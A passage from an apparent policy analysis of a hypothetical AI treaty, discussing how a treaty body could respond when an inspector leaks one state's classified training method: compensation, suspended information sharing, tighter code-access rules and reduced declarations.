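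The Chemical Weapons Convention largely rules out financial compensation for a leak. Under its confidentiality annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, and the organisation's policy leaves any compensation to governments. *OPCW Responsibility vis-à-vis Breaches of Confidentiality by its Staff* notes that this sets the OPCW apart from other international organisations. The rule protects the OPCW's budget from enormous claims, but it leaves the injured state to bear the whole loss caused by an inspector's dishonesty.

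An AI treaty body could afford limited compensation for a leak, but not the full value of a military secret, which nobody could agree on anyway. The run used about 210,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $420,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, but the research behind the method may have cost a hundred times as much, and its military advantage has no market price. A fixed payment for each secrecy level would avoid the argument and spare State A from describing its loss in detail. If the payment for a HIGHLY PROTECTED secret were $10 million and the treaty had 100 members, each would contribute $100,000 on average. The payment should be well below the value of a useful method, so that no government is tempted to leak its own. If a member government was responsible for the leak, it should pay the whole amount.

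State A will probably care more about preventing the next leak, and it could ask the treaty body to stop sharing State A's information with State B. That is reasonable while investigators have real evidence against State B, but a state could also make an accusation just to escape scrutiny. The suspension should cover only the kind of information that leaked and end after 90 days unless the confidentiality commission extends it. During the suspension, three experts from other countries could answer State B's questions about whether State A is complying. The later AI draft would have to change to permit even this limited suspension, because it gives the United States and China everything the treaty body receives.

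State A could also demand tighter limits on who can read its code. The ministry might let one inspector read the program instead of three, and give the other two only software that returns yes or no. If the old arrangements caused the leak, changing them is more useful than any punishment. But fraud is easier to miss when fewer inspectors read the code, so the treaty body should get something in return, such as more checkpoints to test. If the leak came from the ministry's own engineers, the inspections don't need to change.

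The worst outcome for the treaty is that State A stops declaring its runs. It could do this without announcing it, by describing its techniques too vaguely to be useful or by buying its next 512 chips through a front company and never registering them. State B would then suspect cheating and might do the same. If it did, the treaty body would lose sight of both states' military programmes because of one dishonest inspector.

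The treaty could give State A a lawful alternative by allowing it a reduced declaration for its next two runs. State A would still report the chips, dates, size band and starting point, but the names of its techniques would stay at the ministry, where inspectors could check them against the approved list. It could keep training in the meantime, since a victim shouldn't lose its programme because the treaty body failed to keep a secret. If it refused to make even this declaration, its approval to train should lapse. That would be hard on a government that had just lost a valuable method, but without such a rule any state could escape inspection by arranging a leak.
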